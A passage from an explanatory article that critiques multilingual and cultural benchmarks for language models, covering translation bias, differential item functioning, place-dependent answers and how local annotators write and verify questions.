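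In a later comparison, local exams matched users' preferences no better than a translated test did. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three models of similar strength, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in two variants. The "thinking" variant works through a problem in writing before it replies, and the other replies at once. Scores on INCLUDE had a correlation of −0.26 with LMArena ratings, so the variants that did better on local exam questions were, if anything, slightly less popular. For a translated mathematics contest, the correlation was −0.09.

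The thinking variants scored much higher on both tests, but voters often didn't prefer them to the others. INCLUDE scores also correlated at 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder English relative of MMLU. Skorobogat and colleagues examined one model's mistakes on INCLUDE and found that most came from missing or wrong facts and few from misreading the question. In Bengali and Chinese, gaps in knowledge accounted for over 96 percent of the mistakes. They conclude that INCLUDE measures factual recall and is a poor measure of command of a language.

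One proposed alternative is round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English passage into another language and back. A second model compares the result with the original and deducts points for lost or altered meaning. The share of passages that scored well correlated at 0.94 with LMArena ratings. This is unlikely to be luck, since only 6 of the 720 possible orderings of six models would match the ratings at least this closely.

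The negative correlation for INCLUDE is much weaker evidence. With six items, a correlation of −0.26 has an interval from about −0.88 to 0.70, which includes the 0.68 that Wu and colleagues found for CMMLU. The six items are three models counted twice, so the result depends heavily on how thinking affects scores.

Round-trip translation can also expose differences between languages that a score near 90 percent might hide. In a harder version of the test, each passage goes through four languages before it returns to English. Gemma 4 31B returned 89 percent of passages in good shape from chains of widely used languages, but only 32 percent from an African and a South American chain. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, so a bad result can't show which of the four caused the errors. The test also doesn't ask any questions about Africa, so a model could translate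 a passage into perfect Swahili without knowing anything about Tanzanian law.

### How these results can all be true

Translated questions can rank models as local ones do, even though a Chinese exam follows users' preferences better than translated MMLU does. These findings are compatible because two tests can agree closely and still differ in how well they correlate with a third measure. If one test has a correlation of 0.68 with users' votes and another has 0.47, the correlation between the tests can still be as high as 0.97. Two exams can order models almost identically, and the few models they rank differently can account for the difference in how well the exams match the votes.

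How well two measures of quality agree also depends on which models are compared. Across 29 models of very different sizes, most of the differences come from general ability, which nearly all tests reflect. Skorobogat and colleagues picked models of the same class, which removes most of the differences in general ability. The main remaining difference is whether a model thinks before it replies, which helps on exams but does little for its popularity with voters. INCLUDE can therefore agree well with translated MMLU in Lithuanian when the models vary widely, yet disagree with voters' preferences when the models are similar.

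The studies also use different standards of success. Thellmann and colleagues judge a translated test by how well it predicts scores on a local test, while Skorobogat and colleagues judge a test by how well it predicts votes. A benchmark of Lithuanian exam questions fails the second standard because it measures knowledge, but someone who wants to know the rules for driving in Lithuania would probably not consider that a failure.

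### What votes leave out

One advantage of LMArena ratings is that the requests come from users. But Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 requests in each of six languages, from LMArena's predecessor and a similar collection called WildChat, and found that 30 to 45 percent were writing tasks. A model can therefore earn a high rating on LMArena by writing good letters and stories, even if it knows little about local affairs. Wu and colleagues also caution that people use both sites largely for research, so the requests may not resemble those of the general public.

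They found much the same mix of tasks in every language and inferred that users around the world have similar interests. The categories are too broad to support that inference. If a German and a Russian each ask for help with a letter to a landlord, both requests count as writing, but the two letters would have to follow different tenancy laws to be correct.

Voters who ask a question because they want to know the answer also usually can't tell whether a reply is right, and may prefer the clearer or more confident one. If the bar owner in São Paulo asks about licensing fees and gets two well-written replies with different amounts, the owner will probably vote for the better-written one. A test with a reference answer would catch the error if its answer is correct for Brazil.

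Finally, an Elo rating only measures how often people prefer one model to another, so if every model is bad at Amharic, the least bad one still ranks first. Amharic and Swedish ratings also come from different people with different requests, so the difference between them does not measure how much worse a model serves Ethiopians than Swedes.

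## Can biased questions be found one at a time?

A score for a whole benchmark can't show which of its questions are biased. If developers could find those questions, they could correct or drop them and still use the translated benchmark to compare performance across languages. Companies that write exams for people have tried to do this for decades.

If fewer Swedes than Americans answer a question correctly, the question may still be fair, because the Swedes may know less about the subject. Test developers therefore compare Swedes and Americans with similar total scores. If one group does much better on a question, the question shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning*, repeat a well-known example, a question about where a bird with webbed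 feet is most likely to live. The Swedish translation had "swimming feet", which gave away the answer (in the sea).

If a test is biased, its total score may match people badly. According to Zieky's *A DIF Primer* (2003), the American testing organization ETS deals with this in two rounds. It removes the questions with high DIF from the total score, then matches people again using the score on the remaining questions.

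### Measuring the difficulty of one question

Item response theory gives a more exact version of the same idea. Its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, describes each test-taker by an ability θ and each item by a difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (*b*), the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent, and it falls as the item gets harder. Both are measured in logits.

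In a benchmark, the test-takers are language models and the groups are language versions. The same models take every version, but a model may well be weaker in Swahili than in English. To allow for this, researchers use anchor items, which they assume differ in difficulty between the languages only because of this general gap in ability.

Suppose a model has θ = 0, and an item has b = 0 in English and b = 2 in Swahili. The anchor items are harder in Swahili by 0.5 on average. If this item followed the same pattern, it would have b = 0.5 in Swahili, and the model would get it right 38 percent of the time. With b = 2, the model gets it right only 12 percent of the time. The general difference between the languages explains 0.5 of the shift, and the remaining 1.5 is the item's DIF.

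### Two translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to about 100 openly available models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models answered 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages and the 250 school arithmetic problems of Multilingual GSM (MGSM) in eleven languages.

Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least as anchors. In MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They flagged an item if its unexplained shift from English was statistically significant, after a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the flags.

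An item's difficulty in one language only moderately predicted its difficulty in another. The rank correlation of item difficulty between pairs of languages averaged 0.50 for MGSM and 0.52 for Global MMLU. In MGSM it ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. The standard deviation of an MGSM item's rank across languages was typically 48.5 places, compared with about 70 if the rankings were unrelated.

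On Global MMLU, the share of flagged items was similar in five of the six translated languages:

| Language | Items flagged | Average unexplained shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

On average, 31.8 percent of the tested items are flagged, or 24 percent without Swahili. On MGSM the average is 48.3 percent, ranging from 34 percent to 63 percent, with Swahili and Telugu both at the top. If the anchors are included and counted as sound, the flagged share of MGSM falls to about 36 percent.

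Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items and not to whole languages, so developers could in principle fix it by retranslating or removing those items. The Swahili result fits this conclusion badly. Small models may know so little Swahili that they often guess, and Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF only with the one-parameter model, which has no term for guessing, although they also fitted models that have one. Suppose a typical model gets one item right 95 percent of the time in English and another 40 percent. In Swahili it guesses among four options and gets each right 25 percent of the time. The first item has become harder by 4.0 logits and the second by 0.7. If the anchors put the general shift halfway between, each item has an unexplained shift of about 1.7 logits, in opposite directions, even though both translations are correct.

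### Are science questions steadier?

Difficulty rankings were more similar across languages for science and medical questions than for other subjects, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.49. Dhar and colleagues say this is because science questions test well-defined reasoning or unambiguous facts, while the difficulty of other questions depends more on cultural knowledge and phrasing, which translation disturbs.

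But their own count of flagged items points the other way. The table sets it beside the share of questions that Singh and colleagues' annotators had labelled culturally sensitive in the larger Global MMLU sample:

| Subject group | Items flagged for DIF | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 45.1% | 2% |
| Social sciences | 35.3% | 35% |
| Business | 32.6% | 18% |
| General knowledge and other | 28.2% | 64% |
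| Medicine | 25.9% | 5% |
| Humanities | 23.5% | 68% |

The humanities have the fewest DIF flags, but they should have the most if DIF mostly detected cultural content. The 400 questions may have a different mix from the larger sample, but that could hardly reverse the ranking.

Both findings about science can be true. If a set contains some very easy and some very hard questions, their order of difficulty stays the same even when the difficulty of individual questions shifts fairly far. The significance test is also more sensitive when about half of the models answer a question correctly, which for small models is probably more common in STEM. The order of difficulty is therefore more stable for science questions, but there is no good evidence that they have less DIF.

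MGSM also casts doubt on the explanation. Its arithmetic questions should be about as independent of culture as any, yet their difficulty ranking was no more stable than that of the non-science questions.

### What a flag can mean

Bad data is a likely cause of the score gaps between languages in MGSM. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English but 80.0 in French, lower than its score in Swahili. Part of the problem was that a widely used version of the test scored answers with a program built for English number formats, which would read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Adapting the program to French formats raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points.

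The rest came mostly from mistranslations, although professional translators had done the work. In one German problem, "every second glass" at a reduced price had become "each additional glass", which changes the calculation. Peter and colleagues retranslated questions that most strong models got wrong, and also reworded 22 of the English originals. After these changes, GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, or three questions.

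Dhar and colleagues used the original MGSM, so some of their flags probably mark these mistranslations. Their scoring program was different and may not have had the same fault with numbers. Mistranslated items need repair, but their errors have nothing to do with culture. Any method that relies on wrong answers will also miss some errors. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models worked out what was meant and solved it. Peter and colleagues found that error only by reading the question.

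Research on school exams suggests that it is harder to explain why a question was flagged as possibly biased than to flag it. Gierl and colleagues examined sixth-grade tests that pupils in Alberta, Canada, took in English or French. Statistical tests for differential item functioning (DIF) flagged seven mathematics items and 26 social studies items. Reviewers who compared the two versions found differences due to translation in only two of the mathematics items and six of the social studies items. Some of the others may reflect real differences in what the two groups had learned, which a test ought to detect. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of 42,180 items from American state tests, points to a similar cause, since many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the tests were supposed to cover.

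Even when reviewers have an explanation for a question's DIF, their revisions only partly work. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, Allalouf (2018) describes a panel that discussed why each of 37 questions translated from Hebrew into Russian had shown DIF, then revised them. The DIF shrank in 27 of them, significantly in 12, and grew in 8.

As with the alcohol question, whether a flagged question is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. Zieky describes a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

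### Bias that affects every question

DIF analysis has a more basic blind spot. If translation makes every item harder by the same amount, no item stands out. The formula shows why. Adding 1 to every difficulty has exactly the same effect as subtracting 1 from every ability:

σ(θ − (b + 1)) = σ((θ − 1) − b)

The answers alone can't show which of the two has happened. In the Swahili example, the analysis attributed the general shift of 0.5 to the models' weakness in Swahili. The shift could equally come from a bias that all the anchors share, such as assuming some familiarity with American schools.

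The choice of anchors also determines which items look biased. In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) imagine giving three arithmetic questions to primary and secondary school pupils. The difference in difficulty between questions 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of question 1 relative to them changes. An analysis that uses questions 2 and 3 as anchors flags question 1, while one that uses question 1 as the anchor flags the other two. Both analyses fit the answers equally well, but the share of secondary pupils who pass the test is half under the first and about 10 percent under the second.

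Dhar and colleagues' rule of picking the items with the steadiest ranks is a sensible convention, but a stable rank only means that an item moved along with the others. If almost all of a benchmark's questions are about the United States, its steadiest items will be about the United States too.

The translation method can also shift scores for a whole language at once. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared human translations of the same items with translations by a language model. Models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 benchmark-language pairs, probably because these translations stay closer to the English. On the reading test Belebele, for example, accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.7 percent. If a developer had the Hindi version translated by people and the Swedish one by a model, a DIF analysis would attribute much of the resulting difference to better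 command of Swedish.

Detecting a general bias requires evidence from outside the test. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (Van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) cites an experiment in which Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better at sorting photographs of the same objects. Results from the photographs alone would have suggested that the Scottish children were better at sorting. For school tests, *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (Humphry and Montuoro, 2021) proposes estimating ability from a broader test and then checking whether each group does as well as expected on one part of it. A benchmark developer could do something similar by adding locally written questions, though their difficulty would have to be known.

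### Questions whose answer depends on the place

For XLQA, Roh and colleagues instead searched existing English benchmarks for questions whose correct answer changes with the country, like the one about how long the Twin Towers took to build. Besides the American and Korean answers, that question has a Chinese one, six years, for a complex in Tianjin.

Roh and colleagues took their questions from three English sets, MKQA, MLQA and HotpotQA, and removed duplicates and questions without an answer. GPT-4.1 translated the rest into Korean, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, and then back into English. The researchers discarded a question in every language if GPT-4.1 judged that any of its back-translations had changed the meaning.

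GPT-4.1 then searched the web and answered each version for a region where people mainly speak that language. It had to cite a source, preferably Wikipedia. If an answer differed in meaning from the English one, three speakers of the language on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk checked whether the source supported the answer and whether the question depended on the place. The work paid $5 per 100 questions. Roh and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of the three agreed on both points.

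Of the 3,000 questions in XLQA, 2,356 had a different answer in at least one language. Roh and colleagues give this as 73.9 percent, but 2,356 out of 3,000 is 78.5 percent. Their percentages all fit a total of about 3,190 questions. Arabic had the most differing answers (1,471) and Vietnamese the fewest (909).

Either figure probably far overstates how many questions have answers that depend on place. The published examples include "When was the last time the Lakers made the playoffs?" and "Who won America's Got Talent in 2015?" Each has one correct answer wherever it is asked. If GPT-4.1 gave different answers in Arabic and English, at least one was probably wrong or out of date. Most annotators agreed with one another, but they could agree that two sources differed without asking whether both could be right. *MAPLE* (2026), which also collects questions of this kind, has a stricter check.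 Its annotators see the answers for two named countries and must say whether each is correct and whether the correct answer differs between the countries.

Roh and colleagues also tested four smaller models on XLQA. The best, Gemma 3 12B, matched the reference answer exactly on 43 percent of the questions in English and 22 percent in Korean. Averaged over the eight languages, it scored 42.7 percent on questions with the same answer everywhere and 20.1 percent on those with differing answers. Roh and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of local knowledge. But Gemma's English score fell by almost as much, from 59.1 to 37.7 percent, even though the original English questions and answers had not changed, so many of the questions with differing answers must be harder in any language. There is still some sign of extra difficulty outside English, where Gemma's score on questions with differing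 answers averaged 44 percent of its score on the others, compared with 64 percent in English.

XLQA also has only one reference answer per language, even for languages that many countries share, such as Arabic. Mor-Lan and colleagues avoided this in LocQA, the set that includes the question about the drinking age. They chose 44 questions whose answers clearly depend on the place, and bilingual annotators answered them for 49 countries and regions in 12 languages. When 32 models answered in languages other than English, half of the replies included the American answer, though it would be correct in only 26 percent of cases. Usually the model gave it alongside a correct local answer, but in 6.5 percent of replies the American answer replaced the local one. With only 44 hand-picked questions, LocQA can't show how common place-dependent questions are in ordinary benchmarks.

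A developer who finds a place-dependent item can repair it by naming the place, as with the drinking age, or by storing an answer for each country. The question about *America's Got Talent* needs only a correct reference answer. If it is about as hard in Korean as the anchors predict, it will also pass a DIF analysis, though perhaps nobody in Korea wants to know who won. XLQA's annotators checked answers and sources, and the DIF analysis used only models' right and wrong replies, so neither involved a person judging whether the question was interesting.

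## What changes when local people write the questions?

A Korean who writes questions for Koreans is unlikely to ask who won *America's Got Talent*. The reference answers should be right for Korea, and the questions can't contain translation errors because they don't need translating. Questions written by local people can therefore avoid all three faults of the translated question about buying alcohol.

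Local people also write questions about facts that English-speaking authors would rarely come across. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 1,064 questions with short, checkable answers in 11 language groups, including Thai and Portuguese. They looked for direct evidence in English for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43.

In some of these benchmarks, local people choose the subject, while in others they only fill in a form that someone else designed. Researchers then decide whose answers to accept and which questions to throw out.

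### Who thinks of the question?

Myung, Lee and colleagues (*BLEND*, 2024) asked people from 16 countries or regions for questions about everyday matters such as food, sport and work. They dropped duplicates and every question that could apply to only one place. They then put the remaining 500 to people in all 16 places with the country's name filled in, as in "What do people eat on their birthday in Ethiopia?" Koreans asked the same question about South Korea gave answers that included seaweed soup and cake.

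The answers are more local than the questions. A question about a habit that exists only in Seoul could not be included, because people in Addis Ababa had to be able to answer it too.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) started from peculiarities of daily life that participants described, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each description into a multiple-choice question in English, such as "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" The participant could edit the question, then reworked it until a chatbot answered it wrongly. The observations are therefore local, but the wording is partly AI-generated, and facts that the chatbot reliably got right tended to drop out.

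Local people had less freedom in *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 question templates with gaps for details such as a country, a person or a dish, and two annotators from each of 20 countries filled them in. Each template fixes the kind of reasoning, such as counting or putting events in order, so that it stays the same from Egypt to Japan. The annotators wrote each question in English and then translated it into their own language, so the local versions are still translations from English, but the English originals were written by people who know the place.

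Elsetohy and colleagues also told the annotators to take the wrong options from the same culture as the right answer. In the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, by contrast, the wrong options are other countries' answers. For the most common spice or herb in Greek dishes, the choices are black pepper, cumin, epazote and oregano, and a model may pick oregano because it sounds the most Greek. On CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues got 40 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, without using the questions. They chose the option whose numerical representation was closest to that of the culture's name.

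For MSQA, native speakers took facts from local documents, including encyclopedias, academic papers, laws and forum posts. One Russian question asks for the city and opening date of the first congress of Tver zemstvo doctors (a zemstvo was a local council in imperial Russia). The answer is Tver, June 7, 1871.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on practical tasks instead of isolated facts, using 2,610 short scenarios about 51 countries and regions. In one, someone in China asks about flowers in late August, and the model has to work out which festival is near and what different flowers mean there.

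Many of these scenarios are only loosely local. The 15 annotators came from ten countries, so at least 41 of the 51 places had nobody from there on the team. Chinese annotators who had studied Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese covered those languages. GPT-4o drafted some scenarios by rewriting items from older benchmarks, including the culturally sensitive part of Global MMLU. It based others on posts the team found by searching Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, in Chinese, so a scenario about Serbia may start from something a Chinese visitor noticed there.

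Unlike these five procedures, Arora and colleagues' work on CaLMQA in the eleven better-documented languages started from questions that people had asked on web forums because they wanted the answer. These questions need a paragraph or more in reply and are much longer than those written by hired writers. German forum questions average 305 bytes (roughly the number of characters), while commissioned Faroese questions average 48. Arora and colleagues consider much of the extra text unnecessary, but people who want help usually explain their situation, which hired writers have no reason to do.

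### Does NativQA record what people really search for?

In *NativQA*, Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2024) used a search engine to collect everyday questions on a larger scale. They asked native speakers in places such as Doha, Dhaka and Istanbul to write 10 to 50 search queries about local matters for each of 18 topics. GPT-4 then wrote more queries like them. A later paper on the method, *NativQA Framework* (2025), gives "visit Baladna Farm in Qatar" as an example of a starting query.

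The researchers sent the queries to Google and collected the questions under "People also ask", a box that lists related questions with answers taken from web pages. They then used Google's related searches as the queries for the next round. After three to seven rounds, the 14,412 starting queries had produced about 155,000 questions with answers.

Hasan and colleagues describe the questions in the box as ones that real users asked, which would be an advantage over questions written to order. But Google selects them, and the box doesn't show who asked them, where or how often. A question about visiting a farm in Qatar could easily come from a tourist. Residents wrote only the starting points, and each round moves further from what they wrote.

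Annotators kept a question only if its answer came from a website they judged reliable. This rule may have excluded a larger share of questions in poorly documented languages. The final set includes 84 percent of 16,328 Hindi questions from Delhi, compared with 5 percent of 11,503 Nepali questions from Kathmandu and under 3 percent of 21,009 Assamese questions. Other differences in how the team processed each language may also explain some of this gap.

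Annotators also removed every test question that asks for an opinion. This makes replies easier to score, but it excludes everyday questions such as "Which school in Doha is good for a shy child?"

The conference version, *NativQA* (2025), has about 64,000 questions in seven languages. On the project's website, Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2025) call it "closer to real local information needs" than datasets that rely heavily on templates. That seems fair, but a log of searches made in Doha would be much better evidence of what people there want to know.

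### Who settles the answer?

The makers of the seven benchmarks confirmed answers in different ways and threw out different questions:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Who confirms the answer | What the makers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NativQA | 7 languages | Annotators, using the web page that Google found | Opinion questions, false premises, unreliable websites |
| CulturalBench | 45 countries or regions | Five local judges | Questions where no option got four votes |
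| BLEnD | 16 countries or regions | Five local people, with all valid answers kept | Questions that fit only one place |
| CaLMQA | 23 languages | Forum users; nobody in 11 of the 12 less documented languages | Questions that need only a short answer |
| Macaron | 20 countries | Three local verifiers | Templates that do not fit a place |
| MSQA | 11 language groups | Reviewers, using local documents | Questions with several answers or changing ones |
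| CulturALL | 51 countries or regions | A second annotator | Scenarios that every tested setup solved |

When no document records a custom, an obvious way to check an answer is to have local people vote on it. For CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues recruited five people from each place through the website Prolific. They kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same option, which cut the set from 2,486 questions to 1,227.

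Some of the lost questions were presumably bad. Others may have concerned customs that vary within a country, and the rule is hard on those. Suppose that a share *p* of a country's people would choose a certain option, and that the five judges are a random sample. The chance that at least four of them choose it is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

An answer that 90 percent of people would choose has a 92 percent chance of getting into the benchmark. The chance falls to 74 percent for an answer that 80 percent would choose, and to 34 percent at 60 percent. A custom that half the country follows has less than one chance in five, and if it does get in, the benchmark presents it as what people in that country do.

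The judges could choose several options, which helps when customs vary in ways everybody knows about. If nearly all the Chinese judges choose both chopsticks and spoons as everyday utensils, both count as correct. But if each judge knows only the custom of their own region, the vote splits and the question is dropped. People who answer English questions on Prolific are also not a random sample of Bangladesh or Peru, so four votes may only show that educated city people agree.

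Myung and colleagues kept the variation in answers. Each of their five annotators could give up to three answers, and a model is marked right if it matches any of those answers. The most popular answer to a question got only 3.16 of five votes on average, so many questions would have failed a four-vote rule. The drawback is that a model can get credit for one person's unusual answer, although reviewers removed replies that made no sense.

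For Macaron, three more people from each country answered every question. All three agreed on an average of 90.9 percent of the questions, ranging from 87.0 percent in South Africa to 94.8 percent in China. When they disagreed with the reference answer, the team discussed the question with them and corrected the answer if necessary.

### How the models did

The older results are mostly of historical interest. In the harder version of CulturalBench, the model judges each answer option true or false. GPT-4o scored 61.5 percent on this version in 2024, compared with 92.6 percent for people. On BLEnD's short-answer questions, 16 models averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States asked in English, 51 percent on questions about Iran in Persian, and 12 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

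Arora and colleagues had people rate long replies in five languages. Replies to culturally agnostic questions were twice as likely to get the higher ratings as replies to culturally specific ones. But the agnostic questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and leaned toward science, so they may just have been easier.

Chen and colleagues ran 21 models on MSQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8, and the weakest model scored 26.2. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. Declining a question therefore lowers a model's score, but by less than a wrong answer does.

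This makes some of the scores for single languages hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, where Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a collapse in what the model knows about China, but Opus 4.7 may instead have declined to answer most of the Chinese questions. It declined 39 percent of all the questions, compared with 18 percent for Opus 4.6, and was right more often when it did answer.

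On Macaron, reasoning models averaged 80.8 percent, other closed models 74.8 percent and models with public weights 58.0 percent. Questions that combined local content with arithmetic or counting were the hardest. On CulturALL, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest among the 2025 models, at 44.5 percent. Without search it scored 37.9 percent, about the same as GPT-5, at 37.6 percent.

Scores on MSQA and CulturALL are low partly by design. Chen and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and sent the ones these models usually got right back for review. Lin and colleagues tried to make a scenario harder if more than one of three older models solved it, and removed any that all 15 tested setups solved. A score of 44.5 percent therefore doesn't mean a model fails on more than half of the everyday requests it gets from Serbia.

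This kind of pre-testing can also favor models that weren't used in it, because it removes questions that were easy for the other models. No Gemini model was used to pre-test either benchmark, and a Gemini model leads on both. Pre-testing can't fully explain the lead on MSQA, because Claude wasn't used there either and still finished 16 points behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the MSQA replies, but its grades matched those of human graders on 98 percent of a sample of 600, and the rate was the same for its own replies.

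The language of the question can change the score, but not always in the same direction. On BLEnD, models did better in the local language if that language was well documented and better in English if it was not. On Macaron's multiple-choice questions, reasoning models scored 1.3 points lower in the local language than in English, and models with public weights scored 6.8 points lower. On CulturALL, translating the scenarios into English cut the best score from 44.5 to 36.4 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that translation loses cultural nuance. A simpler reason may be that translation removes the original language, which is often a strong clue to the country because the scenarios give no explicit hints about the culture.

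### Why scores for different places don't compare

When each set of questions has its own authors, some sets turn out harder than others, as seemed to happen with MultiLoKo's Tagalog questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.0 on the Thai part of MSQA and 52.8 on the Japanese part. Chen and colleagues warn that the Thai and Portuguese questions are easier overall, and that the Japanese set has more questions about history and beliefs.

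In their results, eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones, a difference of 15.8 points. If 30 percent of the Thai questions and 70 percent of the Japanese ones were hard, the difference in difficulty alone would put the Thai score about 6 points above the Japanese score, even for a model that knew both countries equally well.

Using the same questions everywhere doesn't fully solve the problem, because a question can suit one country better than another. BLEnD's annotators in South Korea answered "I don't know" an average of 0.4 times per question, compared with 1.9 times in Northern Nigeria. These answers were more common for questions about sports and holidays, which not every country follows or celebrates. The models averaged only 21 percent for Northern Nigeria, which may partly reflect questions that people there found odd, as well as the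 models' weak Hausa and limited knowledge of Nigeria. Macaron's templates have a similar weakness, since one annotator may fill the gap for a dish with the national favorite and another with a dish from a single province.

Comparing different models on the same country's questions is safer than comparing one model's scores across countries. To compare countries, researchers would also need to know how well local people do on each set. If Thais got 90 percent of the Thai questions right and Japanese people got 70 percent of the Japanese ones, an 18-point gap between a model's scores on the two sets would be weak evidence that it had learned more about one country than the other.

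### Is culture a collection of facts?

A program can most easily score replies to questions with one short, undisputed answer. MSQA also requires answers that never change, and its pre-testing removes much of what models already know. This tends to exclude facts that every Russian knows, since models have usually read them on the web. Customs that differ between families don't qualify either, because they have no single answer. Dates, names and technical terms pass these filters easily, which is probably why a test of Russian culture includes a doctors' congress from 1871.

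Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that better facts would not be enough. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people create through interaction, not a fixed stock of knowledge that belongs to a nation. In one of their examples, a Latina student at an American high school speaks Spanish to another, who retorts that her Spanish isn't that good. A model may know that speaking Spanish can signal Mexican identity and still miss that the two are arguing over who is entitled to claim that identity.

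Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 57 papers on culture and language models from 2022 to 2024 and found that many authors admit to related problems. The most common was covering too few cultures, at 40 percent. Another 28 percent said their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group, and 12 percent said their data do not reflect changes in culture over time. Over a third used nationality as a stand-in for culture.

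Zhou and colleagues argue that anyone who collects statements about a group from the web learns what people say about that group, and only incidentally how its members live. For example, some people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", and it is also common knowledge in the United States that Midwesterners do this. People can go on repeating such stereotypes after they have stopped being true.

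This objection is aimed at text mining, so it applies most directly to the social media posts behind CulturALL. But it also applies to some extent to asking local people. BLEnD's annotators said what people in their country eat on birthdays, not what they had eaten on their own last birthday. Five strangers answering such a general question are most likely to agree on a well-known cliché.

The best defense of a benchmark that tests local facts is that cultural competence requires them, even if they are not sufficient. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that recommends an envelope for a condolence gift in Japan. One kind of decorative knot is for occasions that people hope will happen again, so it would be badly out of place at a funeral. A model that doesn't know this can easily offend a grieving family.

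This defense works well for a question about envelopes but poorly for the one about the Tver congress, because hardly any task depends on that date. Chen and colleagues say they did not intend MSQA to reflect how often people ask about something, and that its hard questions are not necessarily the important ones. A low score therefore shows that a model lacks local knowledge, but does not show whether its users would notice.

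Other teams have tried to keep trivia out. Elsetohy and colleagues told their annotators to avoid both internet stereotypes and obscure facts that most locals would not know. Lin and colleagues dismiss much of the earlier work as "encyclopedic trivia" and put their questions into realistic situations. But they bring some of the trivia back when they make scenarios harder by replacing a familiar name with a rarer one, such as Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there.

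Zhou and colleagues propose that developers first choose a product and its audience, then work out what knowledge the product needs. For a health chatbot, they suggest, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. This approach would give developers a basis for choosing which facts to include, but they would need a separate test for each product.

Even a fact worth knowing may not interest every audience. Local people are the right authority on the answers, but they are a weaker guide to what outsiders want to learn. A packet of tissues on a café table is too ordinary for a Singaporean to ask about, but a Swedish visitor may well wonder why it is there. The same visitor may not care which word Singaporeans add to a sentence when they are exasperated, which is also a question in CulturalBench. Someone who grew up in Singapore can answer both questions but can only guess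 which one a Swede would ask, so Guo and colleagues showed native-written questions to people from other cultures.

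## How is a translated question tested for foreign curiosity?

CARE-pro has 775 questions in Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. In 462 of them, a speaker of one of these languages asks about a foreign culture. The other 313 concern facts that usually only residents of a town or city know. Guo and colleagues made the set to test a training method in which a model answers the same question in several languages. They describe its construction in a paragraph, a short appendix and two annotation guidelines. The guidelines are the most informative because they contain the instructions annotators worked from.

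### What CARE-pro adds to CARE

CARE-pro takes its name from an earlier dataset, CARE, which contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and about 31,700 replies that people had rated. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) studies how tuning a model on native speakers' preferences affects its handling of cultural questions, so one part of the dataset is for training and another is for testing. In the test, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10. CARE-pro is only a test, and its questions are meant to have short factual answers that a reply either matches or doesn't.

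CARE-pro also covers the two needs that Guo and colleagues consider neglected, with an insider track for local facts and a curiosity track for a foreign audience.

Some evidence suggests that people ask about foreign places in their own language. Guo and colleagues used a language model to sort their training data, 4,885 requests in 14 languages, by topic and region. Of the requests about a particular region, 13.1 percent were in a language not local to that region. But some of the data came from CARE, whose makers chose what to collect, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users ask about other places.

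### Where the questions come from

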